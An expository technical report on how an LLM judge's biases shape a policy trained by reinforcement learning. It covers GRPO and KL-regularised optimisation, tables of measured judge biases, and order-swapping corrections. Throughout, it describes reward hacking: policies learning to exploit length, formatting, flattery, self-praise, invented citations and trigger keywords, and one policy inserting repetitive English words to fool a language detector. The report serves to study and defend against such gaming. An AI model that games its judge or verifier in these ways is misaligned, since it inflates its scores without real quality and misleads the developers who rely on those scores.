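# Which biases of an LLM judge a policy can exploit in reinforcement learning, and which debiasing methods last

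## How an LLM judge becomes a training reward

Reinforcement learning improves a language model by letting it answer prompts, scoring the answers and making the high-scoring ones more likely. Researchers call the model being trained the policy because it defines a probability distribution over responses to each prompt. In mathematics or programming, a short program can often score an answer by comparing it with a key or running the code against tests. No such program exists for an essay, a piece of medical advice or a reply to a vague question, so developers often have a second language model, the LLM judge, evaluate the answers and use its verdict as the reward.

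A judge is cheap to run and can score almost any task, but training pushes the policy towards whatever the judge rewards, including what it rewards by mistake. If a judge gives extra credit for long answers, the policy can learn to write longer ones. The policy cannot exploit a judge's preference for whichever answer comes first, because the training code sets the order. Corrections exist for both kinds of mistake, but most evidence for them comes from fixed sets of answers, whereas a policy's answers change with every update.

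### The training loop

Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MatrixReward*, trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on 2,560 prompts with a larger Qwen model as judge. Their run follows the usual pattern:

1. The training code draws a prompt, say "Why is the sky blue?"
2. The policy samples a group of responses to it, eight in this run.
3. The judge reads the responses and returns verdicts, which the code turns into one number per response, the reward.
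4. The code compares each reward with the rest of the group. The result is the response's advantage, positive if the response did better than its siblings and negative if it did worse.
5. An update to the policy's weights makes the tokens of the better responses more likely and those of the worse ones less likely.

Shen and colleagues repeated the update 480 times. In this loop, the policy never receives the judge's instructions or reasoning. It changes only because some of its responses score higher than others.

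### Scores, comparisons and rubrics

In pointwise scoring, the judge reads one response at a time and gives it a grade, such as 7 out of 10. Coarse grades produce many ties, and the policy learns nothing from a group in which every response gets the same reward. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared true-or-false verdicts with a scale from 0 to 10 and found fewer tied pairs with the finer scale in all eight settings.

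In a pairwise comparison, the judge reads two responses and names a winner or a tie. Training needs one number per response, so the code calculates the fraction of comparisons each response wins, counting a tie as half a win. In a group of eight, a response that beats five of its seven rivals, ties with one and loses to one gets 5.5/7, or about 0.79. Comparing every pair in the group takes 28 calls to the judge, or 56 if the code shows each pair in both orders.

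A rubric is a checklist with weights. For the sky question, it might have three criteria: names Rayleigh scattering (weight 3), explains that blue light scatters more than red (weight 2), and stays under 100 words (weight 1). The judge answers yes or no to each. Zhang and colleagues calculate the reward by dividing the total weight of the satisfied criteria by the total of the positive weights, so a response that meets only the first and third criteria earns 4/6, or 0.67.

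These formats can be combined. Shen and colleagues run a separate pairwise comparison for each rubric item. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) also computes a win rate for each item, adds the items one at a time during training, and uses a frozen copy of the starting policy as the judge.

There is a case for both pointwise and pairwise verdicts. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that item-by-item labels let you work out which of two responses wins, whereas a bare winner does not tell you which criteria it met. But Shen and colleagues' method averaged 63.02 across four benchmarks with pairwise verdicts and 57.86 with pointwise scores. This is the best comparison available, though the same Qwen model served as both the training judge and the benchmark grader, so part of the gain may reflect that model's preferences. The order in which the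 two responses appear can also cause errors in pairwise judging, but not in pointwise judging.

### From rewards to a changed policy

The step from rewards to advantages has a standard form in Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the method that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced:

A_i = (r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_G)) / (std(r_1, …, r_G) + ε)

Here G is the number of responses in the group, r_i is the reward of response i, and A_i is its advantage. "Mean" and "std" are the average and standard deviation of the group's rewards, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero.

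Suppose eight answers about the sky are equally good, but the judge gives seven of them 0.5 and the eighth 0.7 because it has headings. The eighth answer then has an advantage of about +2.47, and each of the others about −0.35. If the bonus for headings were 0.002 instead of 0.2, the advantages would barely change, because the standard deviation would shrink along with the bonus. A very slight bias can therefore affect the update as strongly as a large one when nothing else separates the answers' scores. If the judge had added 0.2 to all eight scores, the mean would also have risen by 0.2 and the bonus would have had no effect.

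The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) also notes that, as a side effect, the division gives larger advantages to prompts whose responses vary little in reward. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty reward signals, notes that a variant called Dr. GRPO omits the division.

The advantage formula describes a single update. To see where many updates lead, theorists usually study a cleaner problem, in which the policy maximises its expected reward minus a penalty for drifting away from a reference model. The penalty is β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another. This problem has an exact solution, which Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, take as their starting point:

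π(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β)

Here x is the prompt and y is a possible response. π(y|x) is the probability that the optimised policy gives response y to prompt x, and π_ref(y|x) is the probability under the reference model, normally the policy before training. r(x,y) is the reward, β is a positive number that sets how strongly the objective penalises drift from the reference model, and "exp" is the exponential function. The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so the right-hand side is rescaled across all responses to make the probabilities add up to 1.

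To derive this result, we differentiate the objective with respect to the probability of each response and require the probabilities to sum to 1. The logarithm of the new probability is then the logarithm of the old one plus r/β plus a constant. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) identifies the result with the Boltzmann distribution of statistical physics, which is much older than language models.

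Rewards enter through an exponential, so small errors can have large effects. With β = 0.02, the headings bonus of 0.2 becomes an exponent of 10, and the odds of an answer with headings against an equally good one without them rise by a factor of about 22,000. The scale of the reward also matters because, as Lamparth and colleagues note, multiplying every reward by a number has the same effect as dividing β by that number. Two judges that rank all responses identically can therefore produce different policies. A response with zero probability under the reference model stays at zero, however highly the judge scores it.

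Actual training runs only approximate the exponential formula. *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (2025) shows that GRPO settles on policies that combine the reward and the reference model differently. Some recipes, including the one in *AgentMath* (2025), drop the KL penalty to encourage exploration. The formula is still a good guide to which way a biased reward pushes a policy, but it predicts the exact percentages at the end of a run poorly.

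### What counts as a bias

*Toward robust LLM-based judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) defines bias as a systematic shift in a judge's verdict caused by something irrelevant to the task, while the quality of the responses stays the same. If a judge accepts "the square root of 36 is 7" because it failed to check the arithmetic, the paper calls that a judgment error instead. A biased judge therefore departs systematically from the quality that the developer meant to reward.

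Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, write the judge's score as the sum of true quality, a bias term and random noise. Their bias term depends only on the response, so it can represent the keywords and tones they study but not the order of presentation. Zhou and colleagues include the context of the judgment as a separate input, which can account for order. Random noise is less harmful than bias. Gupta and Joshi conclude that it mostly slows learning, although it can also lower final accuracy when the training budget is fixed.

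The main documented biases are these:

- Order: the verdict on the same two responses changes when they swap places.
- Length: the longer response wins although the extra words add nothing.
- Formatting: headings, bullets and bold type beat the same content in plain prose.
- Tone: confident, cheerful or flattering wording outscores a neutral or hedged version.
- Keywords: particular words raise the score whether or not they help to answer the question.
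- Self-praise: a response gains by commending itself, for instance by announcing that it meets every requirement.
- Authority cues: citations add credit even when they are false. Zhou and colleagues' example invokes an invented *Principles of Numeric Hierarchy* to support the claim that 0.11 exceeds 0.9.
- Self-preference: the judge favours text from its own model family.

The most convenient recent measurement of these biases' relative sizes is in *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026), which tested five judges on pairs of responses built so that "tie" was the right verdict. Each score is the share of verdicts for the response that the suspected bias would favor, minus the share for the other response. Scores run from −1 to +1, and an unbiased judge scores 0.

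| Judge | Markdown over plain prose | Longer over shorter |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | +0.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | −0.12 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | +0.40 | +0.44 |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | −0.04 |

No judge's preference for the first response exceeded 0.04. Formatting was the largest bias for four of the five judges. The exception was Llama, whose preference for longer responses was slightly stronger than its preference for Markdown. These averages hide large differences between tasks. Claude Sonnet 4 always chose Markdown on mathematics and factual questions but had no net preference in creative writing.

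Readability may not fully explain why the judges prefer Markdown. Soumik showed 30 of the pairs to two human annotators, who chose the Markdown version 57% of the time, compared with 73% to 97% for every judge except GPT-4o. This is weak evidence, since the two annotators agreed on barely half the pairs, but the gap is wide.

The tiny figure for order is a net preference on identical responses, so a judge that favours the first response on some pairs and the second on others can score close to zero. When Soumik ran ordinary comparisons in both orders and recorded a tie wherever the two verdicts disagreed, GPT-4o's ties rose from 4% to 21%. Zhou and colleagues measured the share of correct verdicts that turn wrong once they introduce the bias, which is closer to what matters in a single comparison. For order, that share was 9.6% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 45.8% with Qwen3-8B. For authority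 cues, it was 3.1% with Claude and 12.9% with Qwen. Soumik's tests date from April to June 2025, and newer judges may have different biases, so it is safer to conclude that biases vary between judges than to rely on any one judge's figures.

### Correcting the verdicts, and what a fixed test leaves open

Inference-time debiasing is meant to correct a judge's verdicts without retraining the judge. Order swapping runs each comparison in both orders and combines the two verdicts. Prompting tells the judge to ignore a feature, follow a rubric or reason before deciding. Score adjustment estimates how much a feature such as length contributes to the score and subtracts that amount. Reference-guided judging gives the judge a trusted answer to compare with the response. Juries pool the verdicts of several models or several calls to one model. Normalisation removes a feature before the judge reads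 the response, for example by converting Markdown to plain text.

Researchers usually test a debiasing method on a fixed set of responses, which Lamparth and colleagues call the audit distribution. Once optimised against the corrected reward, the policy produces a different set, the policy-induced distribution. Suppose a phrase appears in one response in a thousand on the fixed set, and the judge scores those responses 0.2 too high. The flaw barely lowers the judge's accuracy on that set. But under the KL formula with β = 0.02, if all responses are otherwise equally good, the phrase ends up in about 96% of the policy's responses.

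Experiments also show that a judge's accuracy on fixed responses only loosely predicts how well it works in training. With GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model, as judge, Zhang and colleagues found that the 0-to-10 scale gave less accurate verdicts than true-or-false answers in all four of their settings. But policies trained on the scale scored higher in seven of eight comparisons, probably because finer grades broke more ties. Gupta and Joshi cite a checker whose ability to reject wrong answers fell from 68% to 17% as the model producing the answers grew stronger. This was measured outside reinforcement learning, so it suggests that a judge may become less reliable as the policy improves, but doesn't show how fast that happens during a run.

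Lamparth and colleagues prove the stronger result that three outcomes of a correction can produce identical scores on the audit distribution: the correction may remove the bias, shift the policy onto another feature that does not deserve reward, or overshoot and lower true quality. Neither a larger benchmark nor perfect knowledge of the true reward on the audited responses can distinguish these outcomes, because they differ only in what the policy later writes. None of the 30 published mitigation studies they surveyed reported the evidence needed to tell a successful correction from the other two outcomes.

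## What decides whether a policy can control a bias

Training changes only what the policy writes, so the judge errors that matter most are those that change with the writing. One way to find them is to split the judge's score into parts:

J(x,y,z) = quality(x,y) + b(y) + c(z) + d(y,z) + noise

Here x is the prompt, y is the response, and z stands for the presentation variables, which the training code sets when it calls the judge. The error b(y) comes from the response alone, such as a bonus for headings. The error c(z) comes from the presentation alone, such as a bonus for whatever the judge reads first. The error d(y,z) depends on both, as when a phrase raises the score only in the second response. Noise is random variation that averages to zero.

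This is an expository model, and real scores need not add up so neatly. A grade capped at 10, for instance, leaves no room for a bonus on an excellent answer. It's still useful because it shows what happens when the training code chooses z without regard to the response. The policy maximises its expected reward, so we can average over z:

reward(x,y) = quality(x,y) + b(y) + average over z of d(y,z) + constant

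The average of c(z) is a constant that raises or lowers every response's score by the same amount, so subtracting the group mean in GRPO removes it, as does the rescaling in the KL formula. The remaining errors, b(y) and the average of d(y,z), can change the policy only if they differ between responses.

The result depends on z being independent of the response. If the code always showed the judge the longest response first, its preference for the first response would reward length.

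### A worked example

Suppose that β is 0.05, that 10% of the reference model's responses end with a summary, and that the judge adds 0.1 to the score for a summary even though it doesn't improve the answer. If all responses are otherwise equally good, the KL formula multiplies the odds of a summary by e^(0.1/0.05) = e², or about 7.4. The odds rise from 1/9 to about 0.82, so about 45% of the optimised policy's responses end with a summary.

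Suppose the judge also adds 0.3 to a response it reads first and subtracts 0.3 from one it reads second, and a coin flip decides the order. This effect is three times as large as the summary bonus, but it averages to zero for every response, so the optimum stays at 45%. The optimum would also stay at 45% if the code always showed the policy's response first and a fixed comparison answer second, because every response from the policy would gain the same 0.3.

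The coin flips do slow learning. When four responses in a group of eight have a summary and nothing else affects the scores, the advantage of those four is about 1.9 units higher than that of the others. If an independent coin flip also moves each score up or down by 0.3, the scores' standard deviation rises to roughly 0.3, and the average gap in advantage shrinks to about a third of a unit.

Some biases that involve order remain when the order of responses is random. Zhou and colleagues describe "superficial reflection", in which a judge favours the later response because words such as "wait, let me think about it" make the pair read like one train of thought. In their example, the phrase appears between the two responses, but a policy could open a response with it. If the phrase raised the reward by 0.2 when its response came second and by nothing when it came first, it would raise the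 reward by 0.1 on average, and its odds would rise by the same factor of 7.4 as the summary's.

Position bias can also hide small differences in quality. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, notes that the bias is strongest when two responses are close in quality. If a judge picks the better response when the gap is wide but the first response when it is narrow, then with random order a slightly better response wins only half of its close comparisons. The policy has no phrase or format to exploit, but training also rewards small improvements less.

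### Random and systematic errors

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) makes a related distinction between random and systematic errors in verifiers, which accept or reject each answer. An error is random if its probability depends only on whether the answer is correct. It is systematic if its probability also depends on the prompt and the response, as when a verifier accepts any answer containing a certain keyword. The false-positive rate stays the same throughout training when errors are random, but it can change when they are systematic because the policy can learn to trigger or avoid them.

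One experiment compared random and systematic errors by planting them in a verifier for sums of long decimal numbers, which a program can check exactly. Before training, the small model Qwen3-1.7B-Base solved 20.6% of the problems. It reached 85.6% with a perfect verifier and 82.2% with one that accepted half of all wrong answers at random. With a verifier that accepted every answer containing the word "python", it fell to 0.6%. Random errors did more harm when the verifier rejected half of the correct answers given by another model, OLMo3-7B, which finished at about 80% instead of 93.5%.

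Random errors in yes-or-no verdicts shrink the gap between the average rewards for correct and incorrect answers. The errors don't average to zero, because they can only lower the reward for a correct answer or raise it for an incorrect one. Gupta and Joshi give the remaining gap as 1 minus the false-positive rate minus the false-negative rate. If a verifier accepts 20% of incorrect answers and rejects 20% of correct ones, correct answers earn 0.8 on average and incorrect ones 0.2, so the gap is 0.6 instead of 1. Correct answers still earn more, and this reverses only if the two error rates add up to more than 100%.

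A judge that prefers the first response can produce a random or a systematic error, depending on how the training code orders the responses. If the code picks the order at random and the preference is equally strong for all responses, the error is random by Egashira and colleagues' definition, even though a consistent preference would ordinarily be called systematic.

### Shared and individual biases

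*BA-DPO* (Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi, 2026) makes a closely related averaging argument about human preferences. It studies Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains a policy directly on pairs of responses in which an annotator has marked the better one. In the paper's model, annotator k adds a personal bonus θ_k to any response that has a given attribute, such as a signature with a woman's name. This bonus is the sum of the average over all annotators, θ̄, and a personal deviation, ε_k, so the deviations sum to zero.

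According to the paper's Proposition 5, a policy can represent the part of the bias that all annotators share, but not each annotator's deviation from it. The shared part is a bonus that depends only on the prompt and response, so it can merge with the reward that the policy learns. Suppose a single function h(x,y) could also represent every annotator's deviation. For any response with the attribute, h gives one number, so every deviation must equal that number. But the deviations sum to zero, so the number must be zero, which is possible only if all annotators have the same bias.

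In the decomposition above, the annotator's identity is part of z, the personal bonus is a d(y,z) term, and the shared bonus is the average of that term over z. The same reasoning should apply to a training run that picks one of several LLM judges at random, if the policy cannot tell which judge it will face. If all medical prompts went to one judge, the policy could learn to write for that judge on those prompts.

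To test the idea, Ferrara and colleagues added signatures to existing responses and simulated 60 annotators with known biases towards gender-coded and race-coded names. A model with 0.5 billion parameters initially gave woman-coded names a probability of 49.8%, and DPO raised this to 96.4%. Their corrected method, which learns the annotators' bias separately from the policy, lowered it to 54.9% with one shared parameter for each attribute. Adding an individual deviation for each of the 60 annotators raised the accuracy of predicting individual votes on the race-coded attribute from 64.9% to 75.2%, but it barely changed what the policy wrote, lowering the probability of woman-coded names only to 54.2%.

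Disagreement among the annotators did not keep the policy from becoming biased either. One class of 20 leaned against black-coded names, which cancelled part of the preference in the votes, but DPO still raised the probability of those names from 51.7% to 99.1%. With an eight-billion-parameter model, the shared correction removed 95% of DPO's shift on the gender-coded attribute and 93% on the race-coded one. The correction works only for attributes the developer declares. When Ferrara and colleagues declared only the gender-coded attribute for the smaller model, the race-coded bias remained at 98.6%, and the correction removed just 28% of the gender shift.

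Results with 227 real annotators were less clear. Their votes favoured longer responses and Markdown about equally, by roughly 2.7 to 1. DPO lengthened the small model's answers by 96 tokens but raised the share with Markdown by only 3.5 percentage points, which was within the variation between runs. One possible reason is that 59% of the judgments compared a long response with a much shorter one, while only 26% compared Markdown with plain text. The correction removed about half of the added length.

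Length raises a further difficulty because Ferrara and colleagues count a response as long only if it has at least 1.5 times as many words as its partner. Length in this sense is a property of the pair, so their proposition covers it only through a stand-in such as the number of tokens. In pairwise judging, relative length also depends on both responses. A response has no control over its rival, but a longer response will more often be the longer of the two.

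Ferrara and colleagues also prove that no one can tell from votes alone whether annotators share a bias towards an attribute or the attribute deserves the reward, because both explanations fit every vote equally well. Separating quality(x,y) from b(y) therefore requires something else, such as the developer's decision about what counts as quality or a set of judgments known to be unbiased.

### Control incentives

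Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, offer a way to check a training setup before running it. They draw a causal influence diagram, a graph with arrows from causes to effects, in which one node is the agent's decision and another is its utility. An agent has an instrumental control incentive on a variable X if its expected utility would change when its decision could act through X alone. Formally, for every optimal policy,

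E[U_{X_d} | context] ≠ E[U | context]

U is the utility, and U_{X_d} is the utility if X took the value that decision d would give it and everything else stayed the same. Everitt and colleagues prove that a graph allows an incentive to control X exactly when a directed path runs from the decision through X to the utility.

In our case, the decision is the response and the utility is the judge's score. A path runs from the response through its length to the score. An arrow runs from the order to the score, but none runs from the response to the order, so the policy has no incentive to control the order. As *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) explains, an outcome with no path from the decision does not depend on the choice of policy.

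Everitt and colleagues separate this incentive from the value of control, which is what the agent would gain if it could set X. In the worked example, order has a positive value of control because a policy that could always go first would earn an extra 0.3. A judge can therefore have a very large bias that the policy can't learn to exploit. In Zhou and colleagues' tests, order overturned a much larger share of Qwen3-8B's correct verdicts than authority cues did, but of the two, a policy can control only the authority cues.

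The graph also shows where information leaks to the policy. Suppose the policy can see from its prompt that the judge will read its response second. It still cannot change the order, but it can now save "wait, let me think about it" for when the phrase earns the full 0.2. In those cases, the odds of the phrase rise by a factor of e⁴, or about 55, compared with 7.4 without the leak. Everitt and colleagues use the term response incentive for cases like this, in which every optimal decision depends on the variable, here the reading order.

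Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that a graph doesn't show how strong an incentive is. Strategic classification, the study of people who change their features to get a better decision from an algorithm, helps because it includes the cost of the change. *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (Miller, Milli and Hardt, 2019) models a person with features x who chooses the change a that maximises f(x + a) − c(a; x), where f is the algorithm's decision and c is the cost. In the KL problem, c is the penalty for drifting from the reference model.

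In the worked example, raising the share of responses with summaries from 10% to 45% increases the expected reward by 0.035 and adds a penalty of about 0.020. Adding a summary to every response would increase the expected reward by 0.09 but add a penalty of 0.115, so the policy stops well short of that. The penalty is infinite for a feature that the reference model never produces. *Discovering Optimal Scoring Mechanisms in Causal Strategic Prediction* (2023) treats variables that people cannot change the same way.

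Miller and colleagues also distinguish gaming, which raises the algorithm's prediction but not the true outcome, from improvement, which raises both. In one of their examples, a classifier uses only a feature that has no effect on the true outcome, but people still improve because changing that feature together with a useful one is easier than changing it alone. Similarly, a judge that favours length might lead a policy to add useful steps, if those are the easiest way to write more. A policy's control over a feature therefore does not show that the effect will be harmful. Telling gaming from improvement requires causal knowledge, which *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* (2026) notes is often unavailable in practice.

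### Three conditions for a feature to spread

A judge's bias can make a feature become more common in a policy's responses if the feature is part of the response, the policy can produce it, and the judge rewards it. Developers can usually check the first condition by reading the training code. The other two depend on the particular policy and judge.

In one experiment by Egashira and colleagues, the verifier had a planted error triggered by the word "python", but the policy, trained from Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, never wrote that word during training. The error therefore had no effect, and the run looked like one with a perfect verifier. In another test, the verifier wrongly accepted answers whose length fell within a certain range. The policy mostly struggled to write answers of that length, and the false-positive rate usually stayed below 30%. The rate rose higher when the range was wide or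 close to the model's normal answer length.

A policy may not learn to exploit a feature even if it can produce that feature on request. Wang and colleagues added a bonus of 0.5 for one feature at a time while training Qwen3-4B on two datasets. Two of the eight feature-dataset combinations never led to reward hacking: blessing phrases in instruction-following tasks and a special output format in health questions. Yet when asked, the model included blessing phrases in 98.67% of its responses and the special format in 66%. Wang and colleagues suspect that these features were too rare in the model's ordinary answers to those tasks for training to find them in the time available. The KL formula shows why rarity matters. If a feature appears in one response in a million, multiplying its odds by 7.4 still leaves it in fewer than eight in a million.

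A policy learns to exploit a bias only if doing so earns more reward than the alternatives. When Egashira and colleagues made the verifier accept wrong answers containing the keyword "python" only half the time, the policy no longer exploited this error and learned almost as well as with a perfect verifier. This is probably because a wrong answer with the keyword then earned 0.5 on average, while a correct answer always earned 1.

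A policy can avoid a penalty by changing a feature of its responses, just as it can earn a bonus that way. Another of their verifiers rejected every answer in English, even correct ones. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, while OLMo learned to insert repetitive English words that confused the language detector.

### Errors tied to particular prompts

Some errors depend on the prompt, which the policy can read but cannot choose. A bonus that the judge gives to every answer to a question cancels out, like the constant above. A verifier that rejects every answer in a domain does more harm because, as Egashira and colleagues note, it leaves the policy with no useful signal there.

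A wrong answer key is a harder case, because the response that matches the wrong answer does earn more than the others. Gupta and Joshi still class wrong keys as errors that a policy cannot exploit, since they offer no trigger that it can learn to produce. Wrong keys can nonetheless lower the model's accuracy. In one study that the survey covers, researchers replaced correct keys with wrong answers that the model tended to give. Average accuracy across five mathematics benchmarks fell by 1.5 points when 10% of the keys were wrong and by 9.8 points when all of them were.

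The policy can still control other errors that involve the prompt. If a judge rewards flattery only when the user states an opinion, the policy can learn to flatter in just those cases, because the opinion is in the prompt. An error belongs in the prompt-tied group only if no repeatable change in the policy's writing can trigger or avoid it.

### Sorting the common biases

This report uses "policy-controllable" as a descriptive label where papers often write "exploitable", though the meanings differ slightly. Gupta and Joshi call a bias "exploitable" only if it is a systematic false positive that the policy can trigger often enough for training to reinforce it. A bias can be controllable without meeting that test. For example, Wang and colleagues' policy could write blessing phrases but did not adopt them on one dataset.

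Several biases are mixed because either the training code or the response can supply the cue. In Zhou and colleagues' example of bandwagon bias, the instruction says that "90% of people believe" one response is better, but a response could also claim popular support for itself. *BiasScope* (2026) describes judges whose scores change when they are shown a well-known model's name or a label such as "this has been polished by experts". The code can add or hide such labels, but the policy can also write them into its answer. Self-preference is mixed because training can change the policy's style but not the model family it comes from.

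The table assumes that the code sets the presentation variables independently of the response.

| Bias or error | Source of the cue | Class |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Response, relative to its rival in pairwise judging | Policy-controllable |
| Formatting | Response | Policy-controllable |
| Tone, confidence and flattery | Response | Policy-controllable |
| Keywords and self-praise | Response | Policy-controllable |
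| Authority cues and superfluous detail | Response | Policy-controllable |
| Names that signal gender or race | Response | Policy-controllable |
| Response order | Training code | Policy-uncontrollable |
| Option labels and order of rubric items | Training code | Policy-uncontrollable |
| Superficial reflection | Response and order together | Mixed |
| Claims of majority support | Judging prompt or response | Mixed |
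| Well-known model names | Judging prompt or response | Mixed |
| Labels such as "polished by experts" | Judging prompt or response | Mixed |
| Self-preference | Model family and writing style | Mixed |
| Same error on every answer to a prompt | Prompt | Prompt-tied |
| Wrong answer key | Reference answer for the prompt | Prompt-tied |

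## Presentation order and other features the policy cannot set

A policy cannot choose the order in which a judge reads two responses, but that order can still decide many of the verdicts the policy learns from. Researchers measure this by showing the judge each pair in both orders and counting how often it picks the same position both times. Each such case is a swap flip, because the winner changes although the responses stay the same.

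### How often order decides

Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, had four open-weight models summarise 200 science articles from the *Guardian*. They kept the summaries to about a tenth of the article's length to limit the effect of length on the verdicts. Four judges then had to pick a winner from each of 1,200 pairs of summaries, with each pair shown in both orders. The researchers ran the whole test twice, once with the article above the summaries in the prompt and once with it below.

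The swap-flip rate ranged from 24% for GPT-OSS-120b to 53% for DeepSeek-V3.1. The table splits the flips by the slot that won both times.

| Judge | Article above: first slot | Article above: second slot | Article below: first slot | Article below: second slot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 52.3% | 1.0% | 7.2% | 25.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 10.7% | 17.3% | 10.2% | 35.8% |
| GPT-5-mini | 15.4% | 11.7% | 8.4% | 40.2% |
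| GPT-OSS-120b | 19.3% | 5.9% | 11.3% | 12.3% |

In seven of the eight combinations of judge and layout, the judge favoured the slot next to the article. DeepSeek-V3.1 strongly favoured the first slot when the article came first, and the second slot when the article came last. A developer who measures the bias with one prompt template therefore can't assume it will have the same size, or even direction, with another.

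All four judges date from 2024 or 2025, and the cases were hard because the two summaries in a pair were usually close to paraphrases of each other. But the responses that one policy samples for the same prompt are often similar too, so training may resemble this test more than it resembles a benchmark that pairs a good answer with a bad one.

Order can also greatly change a judge's accuracy on benchmarks. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested RRM-7B, a small judge that reasons before it decides, in *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. On one instruction-following benchmark, it chose the right response 29.6% of the time with the responses in one order and 75.8% in the other.

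### The order of a rubric

A pointwise judge, which scores one answer at a time, can still be biased by the order in which its rubric lists the grades. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues, 2026) treats the list of grades and their descriptions as a multiple-choice question. It tested six open-weight judges on ten orderings of a five-point list, with each grade appearing twice in each position, so an unbiased judge would pick each position 20% of the time. On news summaries, Gemma-3-27B picked the last position 31.4% of the time and the first 11.5%. GPT-OSS-20B favored the first position, picking it 27.8% of the time and the last 16.8%. Telling the judges to ignore the order made almost no difference.

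The researchers also ranked four responses to each prompt, once by their grades under the usual order and once by their average grades over the ten orderings. The top response changed on 15% to 41% of prompts, depending on the judge and dataset. Some of these changes may only reflect broken ties, since the usual order gives mostly whole-number grades, which tie more easily than averages. When the judge's prompt listed several criteria to grade at once, moving a criterion changed its average grade by up to 0.8 points on the five-point scale.

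A fixed rubric order can affect training if it raises some responses' grades more than others, whereas an equal increase for every response would cancel out. Suppose that, without order bias, the judge would always give one response a 4 and would give another a 3 or a 5 with equal probability. Both would average 4. If the 5 is listed last and the judge's bias towards the last option raises the probability of a 5 to 0.69, the second response's average rises to about 4.4 while the first stays at 4. The policy could then learn to write responses that divide the judge's grades in this way. This is an inference, because Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues did not use their rubrics in training.

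### How swapping cancels order bias

Swapping works most cleanly on log-odds. The log-odds of a probability p are log(p/(1 − p)), which equal 0 when p is 0.5 and have no upper or lower limit. Let a be the log-odds that response A beats response B when order has no effect, and let b be the pull of the first slot. Then:

- with A first, the log-odds that A wins are a + b;
- with A second, they are a − b.

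Half the sum of the two is a, and half the difference is b. *BayesJudge* (Zhang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) proves this and points out that a single order cannot separate a from b. A judge that strongly favours the response in the first slot may be reacting to its quality or to its position.

Suppose the quality gap a is 0.4 and the pull b is 0.8:

| Calculation | Log-odds | Probability that A wins |
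|---|---|---|
| A first | 1.2 | 0.77 |
| A second | −0.4 | 0.40 |
| Average of the log-odds | 0.4 | 0.599 |
| Average of the probabilities | 0.34 | 0.585 |

Averaging the log-odds recovers exactly what an unbiased judge would return. Averaging the probabilities still favours the better response, because the result is above 0.5 whenever a is above zero, but it understates the lead, and the shortfall grows with the pull. If b were 4 instead of 0.8, averaging the log-odds would still give a probability of 0.599, but averaging the probabilities would give only 0.507.

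The exact method needs the judge's probabilities, but many judges return only a winner. Suppose such a judge always names the likelier winner. If its bias toward the first answer is larger than the quality gap between A and B, it picks whichever comes first. A then wins half the time across the two orders, and the result doesn't show which answer is better.

The cancellation also assumes separability, which means that a slot adds the same amount to the log-odds whichever response is in it. Suppose A gains 1.0 from going first and B gains 0.6. The log-odds for A are then 1.4 and −0.2, which average to 0.6 instead of 0.4. Half of the difference between these gains remains after averaging. Since that difference comes from the text of the responses, a policy can learn to produce it.

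Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *AnyJev Technical Report*, provide a rough test of separability. They extend swapping to longer lists by rotating the options until each has held every position once, then averaging the log-probabilities. If separability held exactly, then with this correction, reversing the list would not change any answer. On two classification tasks with 20 options each, reversal changed about 33% of answers before the correction, averaged over eleven models. After the correction, it changed 14% on one task and 18% on the other. Separability therefore held only approximately for these models, and it may hold better or worse when a judge compares long responses.

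On a task with two options, the same correction cut the changes from 18% to zero. The method guarantees this result because it averages over both possible orders. Likewise, a pairwise judge that averages both orders will give the same verdict in either order, even when that verdict is wrong.

### Fixed slots, random slots and both orders

Training code can give the policy's response a fixed slot, pick the slot at random, or have the judge read both orders.

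Suppose the code compares each of eight responses with the same reference answer and always shows the policy's response first. Four responses are better than the reference by 0.4 in log-odds, and the other four are equal to it. The table shows how often the judge prefers each kind to the reference as its bias toward the first slot grows.

| Pull of the first slot | Better responses win | Equal responses win | Groups in which all eight win |
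|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59.9% | 50.0% | 0.8% |
| 0.8 | 76.9% | 69.0% | 8% |
| 4 | 98.8% | 98.2% | 89% |

Whether this matters depends on what the code uses as the reward:

- If the reward is the log-odds, the pull adds the same number to every response, and subtracting the group mean removes it exactly.
- If the reward is the probability of winning, a strong pull squeezes the rewards together. GRPO's division by the standard deviation stretches them out again, provided there is little other noise.
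- If the reward is a plain win or loss, the verdicts saturate. With a pull of 4, all eight responses win in 89% of groups, and the policy learns nothing from those groups.

A fixed rule can also favour some members of a group over others. If the code compares all eight responses in pairs and always shows the lower-numbered one first, response 1 goes first in all seven of its comparisons and response 8 in none. If the responses are equally good and the pull is 0.8, response 1 wins 69% of its comparisons and response 8 wins 31%. The numbering is unrelated to the text, so the effect averages out over many groups, but it adds noise to each update.

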